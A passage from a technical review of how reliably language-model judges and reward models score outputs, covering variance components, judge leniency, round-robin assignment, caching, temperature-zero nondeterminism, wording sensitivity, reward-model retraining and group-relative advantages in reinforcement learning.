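| MT-Bench: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |
| MindEval: Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.523 | 0.159 |
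| MindEval: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.280 | 0.069 |
| MindEval: GPT-5.2 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.207 |
| MindEval: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| MindEval: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.155 | 0.061 |

The MT-Bench judges ran at temperature 0, so σ²(e) is probably a small part of the residual, but one call per answer isn't enough to confirm this.

The two zero estimates for generations are uncertain support for Zhu and colleagues' view that stronger models give more uniform answers. Leaving σ²(pg) out of the statistical model makes the generation estimate too low, as it did in the running example, and with five judges the shortfall is about a fifth of σ²(pg). If most of the residual were σ²(pg), the true generation component could be as high as 0.13 for Gemini and 0.17 for Claude, both above the published estimate for GPT-5.2.

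The judge component reflects differences in leniency. Qwen averaged 5.99 on MT-Bench when Claude was the judge and 8.39 when Llama was. Adding questions and answers doesn't narrow that gap, so with a single judge, leniency accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance in every policy's benchmark average.

Averaging several judges does narrow it. Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as the whole panel of interest and define each judge's leniency as its distance from the panel's average. If a team draws ng judges at random from a panel of N, the variance of their average leniency is

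σ²(g)/ng × (N − ng)/(N − 1)

The second factor is a finite-panel correction. The N deviations sum to zero, so if one drawn judge is lenient, the remaining judges must be slightly strict on average. For Qwen on MT-Bench, the variance is 0.947 with one judge, 0.355 with two, 0.059 with four and zero with all five. A team that treats the five judges as a sample from a larger set can't use this correction. Its judge component would be 1.18 instead of 0.947, and averaging all five judges would still leave a variance of 0.24.

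Scoring every answer with every judge takes many calls. Round-robin assignment can cancel leniency with fewer. Judge 1 scores the first rollout, judge 2 the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge. The table gives the variance of a policy's benchmark average under four assignments, each with B calls for each of np prompts. It omits σ²(p)/np, which is the same for all four. σ²(res) is the residual variance, and the last column gives the values for Qwen on MT-Bench with five calls per question.

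| Assignment | Variance | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | σ²(g) + [σ²(r:p) + σ²(res)]/(np·B) | 0.951 |
| All N judges on each rollout | [N σ²(r:p) + σ²(res)]/(np·B) | 0.0070 |
| A random judge for each rollout | [σ²(r:p) + σ²(g) + σ²(res)]/(np·B) | 0.0067 |
| Round-robin | [σ²(r:p) + σ²(res)]/(np·B) | 0.0044 |

Comparing the last three lines proves that round-robin is best. Using all judges on each rollout cancels leniency but leaves only B/N different rollouts per prompt, which adds (N − 1)σ²(r:p)/(np·B) to the variance. Random assignment keeps all B rollouts but may use some judges more than others, which adds σ²(g)/(np·B). Neither added term can be negative. When the total number of calls is a multiple of N, round-robin uses every judge equally often, so leniency cancels exactly. Otherwise, fewer than N calls are left over. Shuffling the prompts first guards against an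 order that follows a pattern such as topic.

The proof covers only each judge's average leniency, and Zhu and colleagues treat leniency towards particular prompts as residual noise. A complete cycle on one prompt also cancels this prompt-specific leniency, because every judge appears equally often on that prompt, but one call per prompt does not.

Using 5,000 resampled data sets from MT-Bench, the team checked how often each judge assignment ranked a different policy first than the full panel did. With five calls per question, this happened 51 percent of the time with one judge, 33 percent with random judges, 27 percent with all five judges on each rollout and 20 percent with round-robin. With 50 calls, the rate was still about half for one judge but only 0.2 percent for round-robin. The methods look this different partly because the panel's top two policies, Gemini and GPT, were just 0.03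 points apart. On MindEval, where the leader was half a point ahead, using one judge changed the winner 20 percent of the time, and the other assignments never did.

Round-robin assignment is meant for benchmark averages. In training, the judge should change only between prompts, so that leniency still cancels within each prompt.

Correcting each judge's leniency once and reusing the correction is risky. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but among the harshest on MindEval. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays and found a difference in leniency within every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores averaging 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores averaging 125 points higher than Nova Lite's. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges' order from lenient to harsh nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of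 0.89 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). For English rubrics, the correlation was only 0.56.

### Comparing policies

Judges can also favour particular policies, which limits how reliable a single judge can be, however many items it scores. Anand estimated this ceiling from about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The systems answered items from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand had screened for large differences between systems. The judges all scored answers from 0 to 5 using the same rubric.

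Each system apparently gave one answer per item. Anand doesn't state this directly, but describes drawing "two further" samples from 12 systems to test for false positives. With one answer per item, the system-by-item component includes differences between rollouts. This doesn't affect the ceiling, but the main data can't show how reliably a judge compares two rollouts from the same policy.

| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge set | Judges needed for 0.8, six-judge set |
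|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three calls. The six-judge set contains only the current models. Dropping only the outdated model from the nine judges raises the MT-Bench ceiling to 0.649, and dropping only the weak one raises it to 0.691.

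The published averages in *CyclicJudge* allow a similar calculation because all five judges scored all five policies. On MT-Bench, the variance between policies is about 0.44 and the policy-by-judge component is about 0.33, which gives a ceiling of 0.57. Without Qwen as a judge, the ceiling is 0.77. This resembles Anand's result, which has the same object of measurement. With only five policies, however, the 95 percent interval for the 0.57 ceiling is wide, running from 0.17 to 0.93 if effects are normal.

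The averages also show how a weak judge lowers the ceiling. Qwen's averages for the five policies ranged only from 7.87 to 8.02, while Gemini's ranged from 7.16 to 9.88. Such a difference in spread counts as policy-by-judge variance even if both judges would rank the policies in the same order.

The grading protocol can matter as much as the choice of judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench items with the benchmark's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both protocols, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. (The six-judge ceiling is also 0.798, by coincidence.) The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to three. The template, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

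The ceiling was even higher when judges gave preferences instead of scores. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, twice in each order of presentation. Anand removed incomplete data, which left 11 systems, and estimated a ceiling of 0.986 (95 percent interval 0.934 to 1). Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, depending on the order. A judge that scores within a narrow range can still state a preference, which may explain part of the increase. The pairwise test also used fewer systems, items and judges than the main study, so comparing the two ceilings doesn't isolate the effect of asking for preferences.

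Pairwise grading adds an error that depends on the order of the answers. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a constant can't correct it. Anand compared this with 53 published improvements in win rate, whose median was 7.0 points. An evaluation that always shows the new system first could produce an improvement of that size from position alone. Running every comparison in both orders balances the advantage but doubles the number of calls.

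Anand also found that differences reported on scoring scales are often small compared with judge error. With 30 items, one judge and one call, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. The median of 60 published improvements, converted to that scale, was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below the minimum for that benchmark, even when all 80 questions were used. These minimums treat the judge as random, so a smaller improvement may still hold up with the same judge.

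The estimates of how many judges are needed are valid only if averaging k judges divides the system-by-judge variance component by k. Anand tested this by splitting the panel into random groups of two or three judges, and the median ratio of observed to predicted variance was 1.01. This is little evidence that the estimates hold for new judges, because algebra guarantees that random splits of the same panel give the predicted variance on average.

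A panel of judges from the same model family would probably help less than a panel from different families. Anand compared five open-weight judges and, after adjusting for how widely each one spread its scores, found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them. Disagreement between two providers' versions of the same model was at most 5 percent of the disagreement between different models.

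### Why percentages do not transfer

It is tempting to look up the share of variance that judges contribute in one of these studies and apply it to a new reward system. The published shares differ too much for that:

| Study and component | Share | Variance it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli, general leniency | 17% | One score for one essay |
| *CyclicJudge*, general leniency on MT-Bench | 18–29% | One score for an answer from a given policy |
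| *CyclicJudge*, general leniency on MindEval | 32–73% | The same |
| *CyclicJudge*, general leniency on MT-Bench | over 94% | A policy's average over 80 questions, one judge |
| Messing, judges' disagreement about answers | 44% | One safety label, leaving out general leniency |

A component's share of the variance depends on the size of the other components. For Qwen, the judge component fell from 0.947 on MT-Bench to 0.523 on MindEval, but its share of the variance in a single score rose from 22 to 64 percent. The scenario component fell much further, from 1.530 to 0.034, because all MindEval scenarios test the same skills with different patients. MindEval's narrower scale explains some of the fall in both components but does not affect their shares.

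If the essays on each question in Sunkavalli's data had varied half as much, as a policy's rollouts might, the variance between essays would be 3,429, and the share due to leniency would rise from 17 to 29 percent with the same judges.

The variance components depend on which models serve as judges. In a separate analysis of the safety test, Messing found that judges' disagreement about answers made up 60.6 percent of the variance when the judges were three leading closed models and 28.3 percent when they were three open-weight ones. For the original panel, the share was 23.8 percent in this analysis and 43.9 percent in the main one. The share also depends on the statistical model's scale, rising from 43.9 percent in the main analysis to 87 percent when a logistic model replaced the linear one.

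The choice of systems has a similar effect. When Anand restricted the screened items to ten leading models, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell from 16.6 to 1.9 percent. Treating the 14 models as the objects of measurement, instead of the 42 combinations of model and configuration, lowered the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.404.

Variance components reported in points transfer better than shares of total variance, because a team can put them into the error formula for its own design. The team's prompts, answers, scale and grading instruction should still be similar to those in the published study, and its judges should come from the same set. Otherwise, the published values are useful mainly for deciding what to include in a pilot study.

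### Consistent judges can be wrong

Sunkavalli calculated how consistent each judge was with itself, counting only variation between repeated calls as error. On the ENEM essays, nine of the 12 judges reached a coefficient of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. All 12 agreed much less with human markers, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

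Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human markers, and the panel's average was 88 points too low by the human standard. The variance components don't include this shared error. The human standard is also uncertain, because the essay collection doesn't document who marked the essays.

Two trained raters scored each essay in a second set, written in English. Sunkavalli had 11 judges score four groups of these essays, and every judge was harsher than the trained raters on every group. The average gap was 19 percent of the scoring range, while the two trained raters differed by about 1 percent. Averaging the scores of all the judges would leave most of that error in place.

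Averaging repeat calls to a judge barely reduces its disagreement with human scores. The average of three calls to Sonnet 4.6 differed from the human ENEM score by 243 points (root mean square). If its calls varied as much as the panel's did on average, a single call would have differed by about 246 points. Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would match the accuracy of a second trained rater, but the best judge did so on only one of the four English groups. The prediction was part of a plan fixed before data collection, although only the author's own records show when.

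Calibration against human marks helped more than repetition. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. This constant correction can't remove a judge's errors about particular essays, but it reduced the panel's typical error from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged by the human marks. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed another 16 percent.

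Adding judges and items can also raise reliability faster than accuracy. Anand used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that three experts had rated. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient Eρ² from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation between the judges and the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and levelled off over the last four designs. The judges' top three systems included 23 to 32 percent of the experts' top three, compared with 19 percent for a random choice.

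Length may be one of the biases that judges share. In Anand's data, it explained 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the three public benchmarks. Length and score were almost uncorrelated on the screened items, many of which set explicit limits on length or format.

Messing compared language-model judges with the majority view of nine people on 50 responses about political institutions. Each of 45 configurations combined one judge, one wording and one temperature, and on average they agreed with the majority 76.3 percent of the time. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80 percent. Configurations disagreed most about the responses they often got wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning sign of error. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since configurations that split evenly between two answers can't all be right.

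## Variation between repeat calls, and between retrained reward models

In Sunkavalli's essay study, repeat calls contributed only 7.8 percent of the variance of a score. A team can't assume the same of its own judge, because σ²(e) depends on the model, its temperature and the servers that run it. A mistake in data collection can also make σ²(e) look like zero. For a scalar reward model, σ²(e) is in fact close to zero, and the comparable chance variation comes from the training run that produced the network.

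### Independent calls

Two calls to a judge are independent if, for a given rollout, judge and grading instruction, the first score doesn't help to predict the second. Both scores will usually be high for a good answer, which is compatible with independence because only their deviations from the judge's long-run average for that rollout, the ν(e) terms, must be unrelated.

Cached replies break this condition. Many teams send their calls through a gateway, software that sits between their code and the model providers. Some gateways store replies and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again. In Anand's study, a caching gateway returned identical replies for 99.8 percent of the repeat cells, so the call variance came out as zero. These data can't show whether the judges were consistent.

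The missing variance turns up in another component. If a share c of the second calls are copies of the first, the usual calculation with two calls gives, on average,

Estimated σ²(e) = (1 − c) σ²(e)

Estimated σ²(rg:p) = σ²(rg:p) + c σ²(e)

If every second call in the running example were a cached copy of the first, the repeat-call component would be 0 instead of 0.20, and the rollout-by-grader component would be 0.30 instead of 0.10. The within-prompt coefficient for one grader and one call would still be 0.57, because the two components still add up to 0.30. But the team would conclude that extra calls to the same judge don't help, when four calls would raise the coefficient to 0.73. If the team treated the grader as fixed, it would report a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.71. Anand's single-grader ceilings should still hold despite the caching, since the noise counted in the wrong component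 still averages out over items.

A team checking for copies should compare complete replies, not just scores. Two independent calls often give the same score on a ten-point scale, but at a temperature above zero they seldom give the same explanation word for word. Turning the cache off is better than adding a random string to each request, because the string changes the judge's input.

### How much sampled verdicts vary

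In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same settings. On SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the pairs.

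Turning sampling off is an obvious remedy. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared it with a majority vote over the three runs, using balanced accuracy against human labels on SummaC (the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries):

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
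| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning sampling off lowers agreement with people, but the evidence is weak because the drops are no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The gains from voting are larger than that standard deviation for all three judges, which suggests that some of the variation between calls is noise that a team can average out.

### Temperature zero on shared servers

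Identical requests to a model on shared servers often get different replies, even at temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable token at every step. The provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the replies may diverge from there.

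Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, audited the repeatability of a language-model judge in two campaigns with 52,988 request attempts. They wanted to study whether a language model can predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. The judge failed to meet their preset repeatability thresholds in both campaigns, so they never reached that question.

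The first campaign used 80 arithmetic tasks with four solutions each. The judge saw some or all of the steps in one solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session and ranked the four solutions by probability each time. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), below the 0.90 they had required.

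The median change in the probabilities was only 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03. The rankings changed because the four probabilities were so close together. They typically spanned a range of only 0.011, and the two closest were typically less than a billionth apart. In 84 percent of the tasks, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong. The rank correlation reached 0.77 when the judge saw half of each solution, but it was zero when the judge saw a quarter, before the solutions had diverged, and when it saw everything, including the final answer. In the terms of the running example, σ²(r:p) was so small that even a small σ²(e) reordered the solutions.

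More calls would not have fixed this ranking. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that replaces each probability with the average of up to 500 yes-or-no verdicts, which would take 748,000 calls. The design did not reach the required correlation in any of 500 simulated studies.

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten candidates in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of these requests again, unchanged, at least 24 hours later, and 78 came back with exactly the same ranking, short of the 99 they had required. This 0.78 is a share of exact matches, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.40, which is a correlation. A single swap is enough for a ranking to count as changed, and half of the 22 changed rankings differed by just one swap of neighbours. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6 percent of all pairs kept their order, which corresponds to an average rank correlation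 (Kendall's tau) of 0.97. The ranking after a day was far more stable than the ranking within one session, because the candidates were easier to tell apart.

Zhu and Zhang replayed the same 100 requests in five rounds on each of two days and found that the day's delay made little difference. The median share of exact matches was 80.5 percent between rounds on the same day and 80.0 percent between rounds on different days. Over five further days, the same-day and different-day medians were 81.5 and 81.0 percent. Medians for individual days ranged from 78 to 82.5 percent, and nothing Zhu and Zhang had recorded would have identified the worst day in advance. These results offer some reassurance to a team that can't score everything in one day, but they cover only one dated model over about two weeks and don't show what happens when a provider replaces the model.

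Switching providers didn't help much either. Across four providers, the median share of exact matches ranged from 74 to 88 percent. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply that is supposed to identify the configuration used. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day's test, and replies with matching fingerprints agreed no better than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet its rankings matched only 88 percent of the time.

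A team can run an open-weight judge on its own hardware, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. When Zhu and Zhang tried this with one model, well-formed rankings matched 98.7 percent of the time on a quiet server, but only 89.3 percent of the time with eight other streams of requests running. A G-study on an idle machine could therefore underestimate σ²(e) for a training run, when many grader calls share the same hardware. The pilot should put the judge under a load similar to that of the training run.

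When the candidates do differ, averaging the ranks from several calls usually gives a repeatable ranking. Zhu and Zhang tested this in another simulation, based on the size of the swaps they had observed. Two separate averages of three calls gave exactly the same ranking 94 percent of the time, and two averages of five calls did so 98 percent.

### Separating the wording from the call

Changing the grading instruction can have a much larger effect than repeating a call. In an early version of their test, Zhu and Zhang had the judge answer A or B, with one letter meaning "correct" and the other "incorrect". When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the median correlation between the rankings before and after the swap was −0.63, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking even though the question was the same.

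Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured wording and call variation together, using more than a million judgments from six judges on three benchmarks. The judges chose between two answers instead of giving scores. For each pair of answers, Feng and colleagues crossed K wordings of the grading instruction with both orders of presentation, and made R calls for each combination. They split the disagreement between verdicts into four components:

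- The call component is the probability that two calls with the same wording and order give different verdicts.
- The wording component measures how much the judge's mix of verdicts changes from one wording to another, after averaging over the two orders.
- The order component measures how much the mix changes when the answers swap places.
- The interaction component measures how much the effect of order depends on the wording.

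The four components add up to the probability that two calls disagree when each uses a randomly chosen wording and order. The calculation treats each pair of answers separately, so the wording component includes both a wording's general effect and its effect on particular pairs.

With few calls, the obvious way to calculate the wording component gives too large a number. Suppose a judge picks the first answer half the time under every wording. With two calls per wording, it will pick the first answer twice under some wordings and the second answer twice under others, so the wording will seem to matter. In the algebra, the error arises because squaring an observed proportion compares every call with all the calls in its cell, including itself, and a call always agrees with itself. Feng and colleagues count only agreement between different calls:

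Agreement within a cell = (ordered pairs of different calls that agree) / [R(R − 1)]

This removes a bias of

(K − 1)/(2KR) × call component

The correction is equivalent to subtracting the repeat-call mean square, as in the calculation of σ²(rg:p).

Feng and colleagues checked the estimator by giving a judge identical text under different wording labels, so that the true wording component was zero. With two calls per cell, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. On another set of 50 pairs, the correction reversed a comparison between two judges. The uncorrected estimates were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3, which made Qwen3.6 seem more sensitive to wording, but the corrected estimates were 0.005 and 0.018. The reversal is fairly secure for those 50 pairs, but its 95 percent interval just includes zero when the choice of pairs is allowed to vary.

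Two calls per cell are enough to remove the bias, although more make it easier to detect a weak effect. Doubling the calls, with the same pairs and wordings, halves the smallest detectable effect, while doubling the pairs reduces it by only about 30 percent. More calls don't measure how the judge would react to wordings outside the study.

The largest source of disagreement differed between judges. Variation between repeat calls accounted for 76 percent of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 89 percent for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of the answers had the largest effect.

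The balance also changes with temperature. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 on 40 pairs with 48 wordings and four calls per cell:

| Component | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Wording, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Lowering the temperature made the judge far more consistent from call to call and nearly five times as sensitive to wording. The uncorrected estimate shows none of this increase in sensitivity because the fall in call noise offsets it. A simple measure of agreement is even more misleading because it makes the judge look less sensitive at the lower temperature. Verdicts under different wordings agreed 57 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 71 percent at temperature 0. The increase in sensitivity also appeared in a replication with 320 new pairs and 24 new wordings. Gemma 4 showed a smaller increase.

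This happens because a low temperature turns slight preferences into firm ones. Suppose a judge chooses A with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. At temperature 1, the wording component is 0.02 and the call component is 0.48. At temperature 0.2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, so the wording component rises to 0.29 and the call component falls to 0.21. At temperature 0, the judge always chooses A under one wording and B under the other, so the wording component is 0.50 and the call component is zero. All the call variation in this example becomes wording variation, but for Qwen3.6 the wording component rose by far less than the call component fell.

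For a team that uses one grading instruction throughout, temperature 0 therefore saves calls but makes the choice of wording more important.

Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Feng and colleagues also combined four calls by vote, two in each order. Lowering Qwen3.6's temperature produced more ties, and the estimated effect of this change on accuracy shifted by 9.8 percentage points depending on whether ties counted as abstentions or were settled by a coin toss.

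### Perfect repeatability

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a test–retest coefficient of 1.000 in a 20-response pilot. A judge that gave every long answer a 9 and every short answer a 3 would also get 1.000, because its scores would be the same on every call.

The paper's alternative, varying the wording of the grading instruction, has so far been tested only in simulation. Each simulated study used three wordings. The estimated wording component averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the component itself. Φ averaged 0.865 and ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90 percent of studies. Three wordings are therefore enough to show that 1.000 is wrong, but too few to estimate the correct value precisely.

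Consistency between checklist items is no better as a test of the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also covers the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures this consistency for yes-or-no items. On 180 answers with ten items each, the coefficient was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, even though the judge had accepted 10.4 percent of the elements missing from the answers. In simulation, with the judge's error rate held at 4.7 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in completeness moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

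Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, found that an LLM judge gave identical scores when it graded the same text again, but different scores when the text was reworded. They took 60 travel plans for groups with conflicting wishes and rewrote each one 55 ways without changing the itinerary or the quality of the plan, for example by changing the order in which it discussed the travellers. Three judges then scored the rewrites from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on all five exact repeats, but the variance of its scores across rewrites ranged from 0.12 to 1.72, depending on the group size and the quality of the plan. Caching could also produce identical scores on exact repeats.

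The other two judges were not repeatable even at temperature 0. For medium-quality plans for groups of five, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a variance of 1.77 on exact repeats and 1.46 across rewrites, so its sensitivity to presentation is hard to separate from the variation between identical calls.

A G-study treats two versions of a plan as two rollouts, so variation between rewrites is not part of σ²(e). If all the judges prefer one version, the difference counts as rollout variance, as any shared bias does, even though Zheng and colleagues expect a person would score both versions the same. One way to detect such a bias is to compare the judges' scores for rewrites that deserve the same score.

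### Reward models trained alike

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored responses with three reward models on a different type of GPU and at a different numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. Retraining changes the scores much more. Two runs with the same recipe can produce different networks because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, and because there is too little preference data to determine every score.

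Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024). Their related paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), names Gemma-2B-IT, a small open-weight model, as the starting model for their ten-network ensemble. They had the ten networks score pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which people had accepted one response in each pair and rejected the other. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

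The ten networks gave quite different scores to the same response, with a variance of about 4 to 6. Much of this could be because some networks score all responses higher than others do, which doesn't affect preferences. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also calculated the variance of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores, which cancels any constant offset.

The two variances allow a rough split into components. With repeat-call variation near zero, the variance of one response's score across networks is σ²(g) + σ²(pg) + σ²(rg:p). The gap has a variance of 2σ²(rg:p), assuming that the networks disagree equally about accepted and rejected responses. Halving the gap variance gives the third column:

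| RewardBench set | Variance of one score | Variance of the gap | Estimated σ²(rg:p) | Share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.19 | 28% |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1% |

Between 72 and 99 percent of the disagreement thus affects both responses to a prompt equally and cancels when one network scores them. It may consist of general offsets or of leniency towards particular prompts, and these figures can't separate the two. The distinction would matter for comparisons across prompts.

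On the chat-hard set, a minority of pairs account for most of the remaining disagreement, since the mean gap variance was 0.80 but the median was only 0.24. The gap can also vary without any change in preference, as when one network prefers a response by two points and another prefers it by five. Networks whose scores are more spread out than others' will produce such differences even if they all rank responses identically.

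Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted changes of order directly. When they retrained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with the same configuration, the old and new networks ordered 15 to 19 percent of within-prompt pairs differently. If the effects are normally distributed, two networks with a within-prompt coefficient of Eρ² order a pair differently with probability

arccos(Eρ²)/π

so disagreement on 15 to 19 percent of pairs implies a coefficient between 0.83 and 0.89. A single network would order about 86 to 89 percent of pairs as the average of endlessly many retrained networks would.

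These values reflect only variation between training runs. The networks shared a recipe and a set of preference data, so the coefficient would probably be lower if each had been trained on a different sample of human choices. The networks in that experiment also agreed with one another more than with human raters, whose ordering they matched on only 65 to 68 percent of pairs.

### Prompt levels in scalar rewards

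The standard way to train a reward model leaves each prompt's overall level undetermined. The Bradley–Terry method sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B as

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)])

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards appears, so adding 5 to every reward for a geometry prompt changes neither the fit to the data nor the ranking of the geometry answers. It does change which answers a team keeps if it takes the highest rewards from a mixed batch.

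Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variance that lies between prompts. For the running example with one grader, this share would be 1.15/1.85 = 0.62. On the HelpSteer2 rating collection, they found shares between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models but −0.01, effectively zero, for human ratings of the same responses. On the older HelpSteer collection, the shares were 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 reward models and judges, and 0.26 for the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the difference on HelpSteer, because it adds variance within prompts. Correcting for it raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.42, still below all 18.

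The reward models therefore distinguish between prompts more than people do. Prompt levels could be mostly an artefact of training, in which case a team should remove them before selecting responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They kept the top 30 percent of responses, ranked first by raw reward and then by reward minus the average reward of 12 other responses to the same prompt.

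Subtracting each prompt's average reward made the selection worse for all six reward models. With raw rewards, the selected responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Subtraction lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points and left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The responses it added to the selection averaged 2.65 to 2.92, while those it removed averaged 3.15 to 3.31. Some prompts in this collection had better responses than others, and the raw rewards partly reflected that. Across prompts, the correlation between average reward and average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58.

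Selecting the highest scores still favours easy prompts, as in the running example. Using the prompt level therefore helps a team that wants the most helpful responses, but not one that wants good answers to hard prompts, because many of those prompts would be left out. The benefit for training is also unproven, since models fine-tuned on the two kinds of selection showed no detectable difference in a preliminary test.

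A reward model that learns from human ratings can be trained on each prompt's average rating as well as on the differences between responses to that prompt. Its squared error on a group of responses to one prompt splits into a part for each. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models on both parts, on both parts with the averages shuffled between prompts, or on the differences alone. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model trained only on differences. The differences-only model ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1 percent of pairs correct compared with 75.3 percent. Ordinary reward-model benchmarks compare responses within a prompt, so they would favour the model that is worse at selecting across prompts.

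Keeping responses that score above a fixed reward threshold is riskier than keeping a fixed share of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold for each model that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer prompts. In the other half, these thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models, so a team that moves to a new set of prompts should set its threshold again.

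## Grader variance in reinforcement learning

A reward model's scores can sit at a different level for every prompt, which makes comparisons across prompts risky. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used methods for training language models by reinforcement learning, avoids such comparisons. The policy samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt, often four or eight, and a grader scores them all. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward:

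A(i) = R(i) − R̄

Many systems also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

### What the group mean removes

Suppose one grader scores each rollout in the group once. Subtracting the group average removes the same terms as subtracting one rollout's score from another's: the prompt effect ν(p), the grader's general leniency ν(g) and its leniency towards the prompt ν(pg). The rollout's own effect, the grader's particular leniency towards it and the chance variation of the call remain, each measured from its group average. The variance of an advantage is therefore

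(G − 1)/G × [σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p) + σ²(e)]

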